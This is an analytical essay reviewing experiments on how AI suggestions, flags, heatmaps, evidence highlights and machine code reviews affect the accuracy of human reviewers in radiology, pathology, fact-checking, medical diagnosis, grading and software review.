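Some systems only mark where the reader should look, while others suggest a verdict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose main categories run from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

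When the suggested category was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct on 19.8% of mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists on 24.8% and very experienced radiologists on 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In practice, this would tend to lower specificity, because higher categories lead to more tests.

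Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between 80% and 20% does not measure the harm done by wrong advice alone. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time unaided, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The scoring was also strict, counting a radiologist as wrong for choosing category 2 (benign) instead of 1 even though neither category calls for further tests. An accuracy of 20% therefore does not mean that radiologists missed four cancers in five.

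Still, there are good reasons to expect a suggested category to influence readers more than a mark does. A reader can reject a mark by inspecting one place and finding nothing there, but to reject a category they have to rate the whole mammogram and prefer their rating to the one on the screen. Neighbouring categories are often hard to tell apart, so even a small influence can change the reader's answer. A system that suggests categories also does so for every mammogram, including those on which a marking system would have shown nothing.

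The theory of the ideal reviewer partly predicts the effect of experience, since someone whose own impression is less informative should give the machine more weight. With the machine in the running example, the ideal gap between the criteria for flagged and unflagged items is about 2.0 for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 and about 3.6 for one with a d′ of 1. Beginners who follow an AI more than experts do are therefore not necessarily too trusting, but their own judgment is less reliable when the AI fails.

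Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied how people changed their minds after seeing AI feedback. Their online survey included 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays and, in Britain, sometimes interpret them too. Each participant received three examinations from a pool of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. They judged each image first without AI help, then with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's decision on the whole examination with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

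After seeing the AI's verdict, students said that they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. Across both groups, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students and qualified radiographers gained in different places:

| | Sensitivity before AI | Sensitivity after AI verdict | Specificity before AI | Specificity after AI verdict |
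|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.3% | 59.9% | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.4% | 84.8% | 49.2% | 49.9% |

These comparisons probably make the AI look more helpful than it was. Participants gave their first verdicts on single images and their last on the whole examination, after seeing every view. A fracture can be visible from one angle and hidden from another, so people might have improved without any AI, and the harm from the AI's wrong verdicts may have been greater than 4.8 points. The sample was also small, with qualified radiographers giving only 40 final verdicts on examinations with an abnormality. Many participants used a phone, which may partly explain why overall accuracy before AI assistance was only 52%. The difference between students and radiographers in switching verdicts is more useful, since both groups went through the same steps.

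### What readers gain when the advice is right

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), eleven pathologists decided which of two liver cancers each of 80 slides showed. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is often an option for only one of them. The pathologists diagnosed each slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once with AI assistance and once without. Half of each session was assisted, so a general improvement between sessions could not be mistaken for an effect of the AI, as it could if every reader started unaided.

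With assistance, the pathologists cut out an image of the tumour, uploaded it, and received a probability for each cancer and a heatmap. Assistance multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the AI's prediction was right and by 0.25 when it was wrong. A pathologist who would be right 90% of the time alone would therefore be right about 97% of the time with a correct prediction and about 70% with a wrong one. Both effects held at every level of experience and for easy and difficult tumours.

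The AI was right in 84% of the readings, so the smaller gain applied far more often than the larger loss. Overall accuracy was 89.8% without assistance and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found a statistically significant gain among the nine of the eleven pathologists whose experience fitted a defined category. That result deserves less weight because the combined accuracy of the two excluded pathologists had fallen with assistance, from 96.9% to 93.1%.

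The AI alone was less accurate than the pathologists, but the combined accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher than the pathologists' own. A less accurate second opinion can help if it errs on different slides than the pathologists do, but it can also do harm if people cannot tell which slides it gets wrong.

Colonoscopy provides stronger evidence of a benefit, because researchers have randomly assigned patients to examinations with and without AI flags. The software marks possible growths on live video while a doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez reviews a trial with 685 patients in which flags raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of that gain came from growths under 10 millimetres. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Because patients were randomised, both groups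 probably had similar numbers of adenomas, so the increases suggest that flags improved sensitivity. They don't show how flags affected specificity, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

A week later, the same journal published a mammography study with a much more favourable result than that of Taib and colleagues. McCabe and colleagues compared radiologists' ordinary screening results with their results under an AI-supported workflow from DeepHealth. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with the workflow, up from 3.76. This was about the same as the rate for 35 breast specialists using the same workflow, who found 4.76 per 1,000. The specialists did not improve significantly with the workflow.

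The general radiologists recalled 10.4% of women, up from 9.06%. This meant roughly 11 additional recalls for each additional cancer detected, and specificity fell by about one percentage point. The share of recalled women who had cancer still rose, from 3.38% to 3.89%. The researchers could not calculate sensitivity because they had no data on cancers that every reader had missed. The higher detection rate suggests that sensitivity rose, provided that the women screened in the two periods had similar rates of cancer.

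The study does not separate the effect of the flags from that of a safeguard review, in which a specialist looked again at examinations that the AI rated as suspicious but the radiologist had passed. Some of the additional cancers may have come from this second look, and radiologists who knew about it may have changed whom they recalled. The lead author works for DeepHealth. In the company's own account, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, Axente (2026) calls the increase an association and notes that the detection rates are adjusted.

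Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the two summer studies and argues that the person using the algorithm explains why their results differ. A simpler explanation is that they measured different things. Taib and colleagues looked at cases that the AI gets wrong, while McCabe and colleagues averaged over all cases, most of which an AI in routine use should get right. With AI, the same radiologist could miss more of the cancers that the AI overlooks but find more cancers in total.

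Sánchez concludes that randomised trials have demonstrated an improvement in detection, including screening trials that changed who read each mammogram, but treats the evidence of harm as a signal from smaller or less rigorous studies. That is fair for the average effect, but large trials rarely report separate results for the cases where the AI failed.

### Do heatmaps stop people following bad advice?

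One proposed remedy is to show readers which parts of the image influenced the AI, so that they can notice when it relied on the wrong area. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The radiologists read all 200 unaided, then with an AI's suggested category, and then with the category and a heatmap, with at least a month between sessions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers secretly moved 30% of the suggestions by one category, making them plausible but wrong.

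For half of the altered cases, the suggestion appeared before the radiologist had decided. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of these 180 readings (36.1%), which the researchers counted as automation bias. For the other half, the suggestion appeared after a first verdict, and radiologists changed a correct verdict towards the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The researchers called this anchoring. With heatmaps, the rates were 17.8% for automation bias and 17.2% for anchoring.

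The least experienced radiologists benefited most, with automation bias falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced made a biased decision in about one altered case in six. When the researchers had not altered the AI's suggestion, accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps and 86.2% unaided, so the heatmaps did not seem to work by making radiologists reject every suggestion.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the raw rates. Heatmaps multiplied the odds of automation bias, or following a wrong suggestion, by 0.38 in the raw counts but by 0.56 in the researchers' adjusted model. The adjusted factor would lower the starting rate of 36.1% to about 24%, rather than 18%. The radiologists also always saw the heatmaps last, after they had seen each mammogram twice and spent a session with an AI that was often wrong. Either experience could have made them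 more independent of the AI.

The errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones, because the researchers changed the suggested category after the AI had analysed the image. If the heatmap still came from the unaltered analysis, it could have contradicted the false category. When a real AI makes a mistake, the heatmap reflects the same faulty analysis, and a bright patch over harmless tissue may make the error more convincing. Pesapane gives a similar warning in his commentary, noting that a heatmap indicates "where, not why".

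Heatmaps did worse when Rainey and colleagues tested them with an AI that made real errors. On examinations with an abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.5% when they saw the heatmap alone, and rose to 70.3% only after they received the AI's verdict. Students' accuracy fell the most with the heatmap alone, from 63.3% to 50.7%. The AI in that survey was poor, and a heatmap is hard to interpret without a verdict, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from better explanations. But it casts doubt on whether the halving of bias in the mammography simulation would hold when the AI's errors are real.

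## What do flags do to people checking text?

The closest equivalent of a heatmap in text is a mark that links a statement to the facts behind it, which gives the reviewer a reason to accept the statement. Other tools mark words that are probably wrong, giving the reviewer a reason to reject them. In signal detection terms, marking a suspected error should lower the reviewer's criterion for reporting a fault there, while marking supporting evidence should raise it. In tests of each kind of mark on AI-written text with a time limit, people found more errors when the marks showed suspected errors and fewer when they showed supporting evidence.

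### Marks on suspected errors

GenAudit compares a language model's summary with its source document. It highlights unsupported words in red, suggests replacements in green, and links each sentence to the relevant passages in the source. In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) asked four people to find the errors in 96 summaries of BBC news articles, with three minutes for each summary. Half of the summaries came with GenAudit's output. Participants found 62.2% of the erroneous words without it and 79.4% with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

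The published result gives the share of errors that participants found, but not how many correct words they reported as errors, so part of the gain could come from participants being more willing to report errors. However, in a separate evaluation on summaries by eight language models, 95% of the words GenAudit marked were errors, so a participant who accepted every mark would probably have reported few correct words as errors.

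In the same evaluation, the tool marked only 40% of the erroneous words overall and 55% of those in news summaries. If it also marked 55% of the errors in the experiment, participants must have found at least 54% of the unmarked errors to reach a total of 79.4%, even if they accepted every mark. That would be close to their unaided rate of 62%, which would suggest that they kept reading. If the tool marked 75% of the errors, they could have reached the same total while finding only 18% of the rest. Without the tool's hit rate on these particular errors, we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

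That hit rate may well have been unusual, because most of the errors were artificial. GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that wrote the summaries, made so few mistakes that Krishna and colleagues told it to add some. It was to change at most five or six words, such as a number or a name, in a way that was hard to notice. Every summary therefore contained a deliberate error, whereas only about 1% of the words in the model's ordinary summaries were wrong. People who find an error in every text have a good reason to keep looking. The four participants were also the best of 23 candidates. They saw the evidence links and the error marks together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

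Developers can make such a tool mark more errors by accepting more false flags. Krishna and colleagues tried this by having GenAudit propose an edit wherever its model had low confidence in a word. The share of errors marked rose from about 40% to 60%, but the share of marks that were correct fell from 95% to 40%. In 1,000 words, of which about 40 are wrong, the original setting marks 17 words, including 16 of the wrong ones. The more lenient setting marks about 60 words, including 24 of the wrong ones. The reviewer sees eight more errors marked but has to dismiss 35 more false flags.

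Krishna and colleagues suggest that many users would accept more false flags because they do not want to miss an error. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) explain in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds* that if most alarms are false, users may start to ignore them and miss more than they would with a less sensitive detector. With only three minutes per summary, false flags would also take up time that the reviewer needs for the unmarked words.

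Spelling and grammar checkers are the most familiar example of error marks, and an early experiment with them had a much worse result. Dennis Galletta and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, who published the study in 2005, asked 33 students to proofread a one-page business letter. Half of the students used Microsoft Word with its coloured underlining. The San Mateo Daily Journal gives the average number of errors for students with higher and lower verbal scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test:

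| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Higher verbal scores | 5 | 16 |
| Lower verbal scores | 12.3 | 17 |

The software could harm students' work by leading them to overlook errors it hadn't underlined or to follow false flags. WORLD's *Bouncing spell check* reports that the software flagged some correct phrases, which prompted students to add mistakes. The totals in the table combine both kinds of harm, so they don't show how much came from missing flags. According to CBS News, Galletta's explanation is that the software had become so sophisticated that some people trusted it too much.

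The software hurt the better proofreaders most. They made about seven fewer errors than the weaker students without it, but only one fewer with it. Among the radiologists who saw wrong suggested categories, by contrast, the most experienced were affected least. The better proofreaders may have lost more because much of their advantage comes from reading every line closely and noticing things a checker cannot, such as a correctly spelled word in the wrong place. The averages are uncertain, though, because each of the four groups had only about eight students.

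### Marks on supporting evidence

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that link key facts in a question to the places in the answer that use them. They prompted language models to restate the question, mark its key facts, and then mark where the answer uses them.

The study tested whether highlights help people check answers. Each of the 63 students judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading-comprehension questions, drawn from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. They had at most two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Since the wording was identical, any difference between the groups should come from the highlights or from chance.

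The table treats a wrong answer as the target. The values of d′ and c follow from the two rates above them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught (sensitivity) | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers accepted (specificity) | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Students with highlights were a quarter faster and more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong. Their lower d′ suggests that they were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so their higher specificity was not a sign of better checking.

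These values of d′ and c are rough because they come from group averages. People differ in skill and in readiness to reject an answer, so a d′ calculated from their pooled rates is usually lower than the average of their individual values. The students differed a lot. If the reported spreads are standard deviations between students and the groups were about equal in size, the fall in sensitivity is about 2.6 times its standard error and the rise in specificity only 0.9 times. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the loss on wrong answers but could easily explain the gain on correct ones.

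The scoring of time-outs also complicates the comparison. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a verdict of "incorrect", reasoning that someone who fails to verify an answer in two minutes has little confidence in it. A time-out therefore counted as a catch if the answer was wrong and as a false alarm if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

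Suppose students without highlights did so on 10% of answers, and students with highlights never did. On the answers they actually judged, the students without highlights would then have caught 69% of the wrong ones and accepted 88% of the correct ones, giving a d′ of 1.65 and a c of 0.33. Highlights would still have lowered sensitivity by 14 points, but they would no longer have raised specificity. The fall in d′ would be twice as large as in the table, and most of the shift in the criterion would disappear. So the finding that highlights made students miss more wrong answers is fairly robust, but the reason is less certain.

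Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest how this happens. In one, the model had to count the field goals a player kicked in the last quarter of an American football game. It highlighted two and overlooked a third, so the fact that would have exposed the mistake was not highlighted. In another, it picked out the right sums of money but left out a subtraction. In a third, it calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights help a reader confirm that the numbers in an answer appear in the question, but they don't help with a missing fact or a wrong calculation. A reader who has matched every number to its source may also feel that the checking is done.

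Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in practice, because language models are right far more than half the time. They combine the students' results with the accuracy of five models on 17 sets of questions, and estimate that highlights would raise the share of right verdicts by about 3.3 points. Part of this gain comes from the models usually answering more accurately when they had to highlight facts. Based on the students' rates alone, highlights raise overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

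If the students checked 1,000 answers of which 100 were wrong, highlights would reduce the number of correct answers they rejected from 191 to about 140, but increase the number of wrong answers they accepted from 28 to 45. Their accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%, although someone who accepted every answer unread would score 90%. The highlights are worth having only if accepting a wrong answer is less than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which will often not be true for someone who is checking answers to find the wrong ones. These estimates assume that students who saw one wrong answer in two would behave the same way if they saw one in ten.

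### Evidence without a verdict

The highlights in that experiment appeared inside the answer the student was supposed to doubt. Jain and colleagues tested whether evidence works better on its own. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output, from bare search results to a full explanation with a verdict and a confidence score, and a tenth group worked without help. The groups averaged about 72 raters. Raters worked in paid one-hour sessions and were told that quality mattered more than quantity, so they were under less time pressure than the people in the two experiments with marks.

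The main results concern 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues chose these because they would let the AI decide the rest. A similar division of labour worked best in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
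|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 43% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The figure of 43% is an estimate from the study's regression, in which the explanation and verdict multiplied the odds of a correct rating by 0.46.)

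Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with either the explanation or the confidence score. On sentences where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Showing the confidence score did not prevent over-reliance, even though the score was low by design on these sentences and the raters knew what it meant. The display also warned them that the verdict could be incorrect.

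Search results alone caused no over-reliance, but they also didn't help raters on the sentences the AI got right. The same was true of the "debate" condition, in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored both kinds of help. The debate display contained twice as much text as any other, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. Help that people ignore can't mislead them, so the lack of over-reliance here is not much of an achievement.

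Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong. The AI can misread a sound quotation and reach a wrong verdict, but a rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly. The quotations also added information from outside the sentence, taken word for word from web pages, whereas the students' highlights only pointed to facts already in the question. This difference may explain why evidence helped in one experiment and misled people in the other, but the experiments also differed in the task, the participants and the time allowed.

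The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that explanations with verdicts do harm. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the unaided group, and only quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would still be about one in five. The p-values for over-reliance on explanations with verdicts were below 0.001.

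The effect of the help on sensitivity and specificity is also unclear. The AI called some false sentences accurate and some true sentences inaccurate, and a fall in accuracy from 61.5% to 43% could come from almost any mix of losses in the two rates.

Raters still over-relied on the AI when they were offered a bonus for accuracy. In another set of groups, raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. On sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61% to 67%. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the explanation and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than the unaided raters. This suggests that lack of effort wasn't the only reason they followed the AI.

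Practice changed the results more. In a later round, raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate without assistance on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The full output, including the verdict and the confidence score, now made raters less accurate overall, multiplying the odds of a correct rating by about 0.73. The raters apparently did not discount the AI's advice enough as their own judgement improved.

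### Professionals who receive a wrong verdict

Doctors who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis also have to check its text for errors, in reasoning as well as in fact. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial to measure how far physicians follow a chatbot's mistakes. They ran it in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group sound suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

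According to the newsletter writer Patel, the group with sound suggestions scored 84.9%, and the other group scored 14 points lower. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses differed by 18.3 points. Patel describes this as a reduction "from AI exposure", which is misleading because both groups could consult the chatbot. The trial compared good advice with bad and had no group without advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 78%, for example, sound suggestions helped about as much as flawed ones hurt.

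The average may also understate how strongly the advice influenced the physicians who read it, because those who never consulted the chatbot could not be misled by it. If the whole difference came from the 70% who did consult it, the difference among them would be about 20 points. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that such training does not prevent over-reliance, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

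The same group later tested a remedy that in effect flags the AI's own advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw general information about the chatbot's accuracy on benchmarks and a rating for each suggestion, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating combined the judgements of three language models. Physicians who received both the information and the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone.

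This is encouraging for marking suspected errors, because physicians could see from the rating which suggestions to doubt. The average over six cases doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the flawed suggestions, accepted more of the sound ones, or both. The traffic light is also generated by machine and can be wrong, and a green light on a bad suggestion could make the problem worse. That risk is greatest if the three models tend to make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

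Qazi and colleagues varied the quality of the advice and kept its source the same. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, varied the stated source instead. They gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, and randomly labelled the score as coming from a human or an AI. They also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. The teachers could then revise it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers took part, all from Greece.

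When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as AI rather than human. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

A harsh suggested score resembles a false flag because it implies faults that aren't in the student's work, while a lenient one resembles a missing flag. By this analogy, the AI label made teachers more likely to accept faults that weren't there, but not more likely to overlook real ones. The breast-screening readers showed the opposite pattern, missing more cancers but dismissing more of the false flags. The comparison is limited because every teacher saw a suggested score. Lenient scores could have misled teachers badly under both labels without the experiment finding a difference.

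The Danish physicians, by contrast, gave an AI prediction less weight than an equally accurate dipstick test. The two results are compatible, since the physicians compared AI with a routine laboratory test and the teachers compared it with a colleague's opinion. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect of the harsh AI score to how able and responsible the teachers thought the algorithm was. In their account, teachers see strictness, but not leniency, as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels and scores but not the teachers' opinions of the algorithm.

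According to Monash Business School, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI score were younger, had postgraduate qualifications, or described themselves as confident with technology. Familiarity with AI evidently did not make them better at checking it. However, these traits tend to go together, so it's hard to say which matters.

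## What do flags and AI reviews do to people checking code?

In experiments, programmers who started from a machine's review found few bugs beyond those it listed, and programmers whose code had passed its tests often kept checking but didn't check the right thing. This happened even though programmers can often check a machine's comment by running the code, which should make false and missing flags less harmful. Radiologists and teachers can't test a doubtful mark or score this way.

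### Why code studies count bugs

Most code review experiments report sensitivity, the share of known bugs that reviewers find. Specificity is harder to measure because a program doesn't divide naturally into sound and faulty items. Researchers who plant five bugs in a program can count how many of them reviewers find, but a comment on some other line could be a false alarm, a matter of taste, or a real bug that nobody planted.

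Specificity can be calculated by treating every line as an item, but the result isn't very useful. Suppose a program has 500 lines, five of them with bugs, and a reviewer comments on four of the buggy lines and eight sound ones. Specificity is 487 out of 495, or 98.4%. If the reviewer comments on 16 sound lines instead of eight, the programmer has twice as many pointless comments to answer and the share of comments that are right falls from 33% to 20%, but specificity only falls to 96.8%.

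Researchers can count false alarms better by including work without faults and recording how often people reject it, or by asking independent judges whether each comment describes a real problem. Few of the studies on code do either.

### Starting from a ChatGPT review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment with professionals, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). They planted 48 problems in twelve small programs, half in Java and half in Python. Most of the problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest made the programs behave incorrectly. For example, one function converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

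Twenty-nine professional developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed up to three programs each. They reviewed one without help. For another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and could delete, reword or add comments. For a third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review themselves but presented it as machine-generated, to simulate a much better tool. The analysis covers 24 reviews of each kind.

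| | Unaided | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed at the start (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed problems that reviewers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
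| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers without a review found half. If the problems ChatGPT missed were no harder than the others, developers who started with its reviews should have found half of the remaining 58%, for a total of 71%. They reached only 50%, so they seem to have found about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT missed.

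That estimate is rough because it combines a mean with a median and assumes that the developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments. The problems that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, as with the mammograms that both the AI and the readers got wrong. The overall comparison is also imprecise. In the study's statistical model, a ChatGPT review multiplied the odds of finding a planted problem by almost exactly 1, but the standard error gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2. Someone who finds half of the problems unaided might therefore find anywhere from a third to two thirds of them with a ChatGPT review.

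Developers who started from the same ChatGPT review tended to comment on the same lines, which may explain why they added so little. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines with ChatGPT as without, but together those using ChatGPT covered 371 lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviewers. On teams that ask two people to review each change, a second reviewer who reads the same machine comments may therefore add less than one who starts from scratch.

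The ChatGPT reviews did increase the number of less serious problems that the developers reported. Two experienced developers from outside the study rated each problem's severity from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (must fix). The planted problems averaged 2.2, the additional problems that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and those that ChatGPT added averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, but the planted problems were clearly more serious than the rest. The final reviews were also longer with ChatGPT, averaging 28 sentences instead of 16, so whoever wrote the code would have had more to read.

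It's unclear how many of the extra comments were false alarms. Developers kept an average of 89% of the problems in each ChatGPT review, and Tufano and colleagues take this to mean that the developers considered those problems valid. But the outside raters judged how serious the problems were, not whether they were real, so some of the problems developers kept may have been false alarms. The complete review doesn't help answer this because it contained no false comments, so developers would have kept everything whether they checked carefully or accepted the comments blindly.

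Neither kind of machine review saved time. Reviewers took about 15 minutes longer on average with either kind than without, although the differences could be due to chance and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Reading and writing comments took an average of 17 minutes with the complete review and 12 minutes without one. A reviewer with a fixed time slot would therefore have five fewer minutes to read the code.

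The complete review could have saved developers a lot of time if they had known it was complete. They couldn't know this because they had never used the tool before, and the absence of a comment was weak evidence that a line was sound. A developer with months of experience of such a tool might stop searching sooner, saving time if the review is complete but missing bugs if it isn't. Confidence barely changed in the experiment, perhaps because a list of problems doesn't help a reviewer understand the rest of the program.

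A comment can also influence what kind of problem people look for. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues (2020), in which 57 practitioners and 28 students each reviewed one piece of Java code, with or without existing review comments. The comments helped people find specific types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. So a comment on one bug may help a reviewer find similar bugs that nobody has flagged. A tool for marking cancers is less likely to have this benefit, because a radiologist already knows what to look for.

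### People who filter an AI critic's comments

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) came closer to counting false alarms in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which tested CriticGPT, the AI critic that did as well alone as with human help. They asked paid contractors to review Python code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. In the assisted condition, each review already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit or delete.

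Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each review covered all the serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Reviews by people working with CriticGPT were more complete than those by people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by people working alone.

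The reviewers therefore mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them but less often adding their own. This is consistent with the human-AI team removing some false flags without finding many of the bugs that CriticGPT missed. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study, by contrast, kept most of what ChatGPT gave them. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but CriticGPT may have given reviewers more to delete because its training rewarded it for finding problems in code that usually contained a deliberately inserted bug.

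People using CriticGPT caught more problems than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms. This could happen if they were simply more willing to report problems, without any gain in discriminability. The comparison with CriticGPT alone is more informative, because McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many comments it made. Its longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more invented ones, much as a lower criterion increases both hits and false alarms. The human-AI teams did better than CriticGPT did at any of these settings, so the people contributed some ability to tell good comments from bad ones.

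This result comes from code with bugs that a person had already noticed, which are easier for people to find than the inserted ones. Every program in the test contained a known bug, so the test also didn't measure how often CriticGPT would lead someone to reject sound code.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. The difference overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Those answers were probably worse than average, so a second rater might have objected to more than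 6% of them without help.

### What review agents catch now

Review agents now explore a whole codebase before commenting on a change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change became part of the program, and people discovered the rest only afterwards.

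The best agent used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, and mentioned the known bug in its first five comments on 71.9% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had managed 47.7%. Averaging the results for the two halves of the benchmark gives a more detailed comparison:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Known bug in the first comment | 36% | 42% |
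| Known bug in the first three comments | 47% | 63% |
| Known bug in the first five comments | 48% | 72% |

Much of the improvement comes from Opus 5 writing nearly three times as many comments. With only one comment allowed, its lead shrinks from 24 points to six. About one in five of Opus 4.6's comments matched the known bug, compared with one in eight of Opus 5's. The other comments may describe real problems that nobody had recorded, but Yang and colleagues didn't score them. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity, but not how many false flags a human reviewer would have to check.

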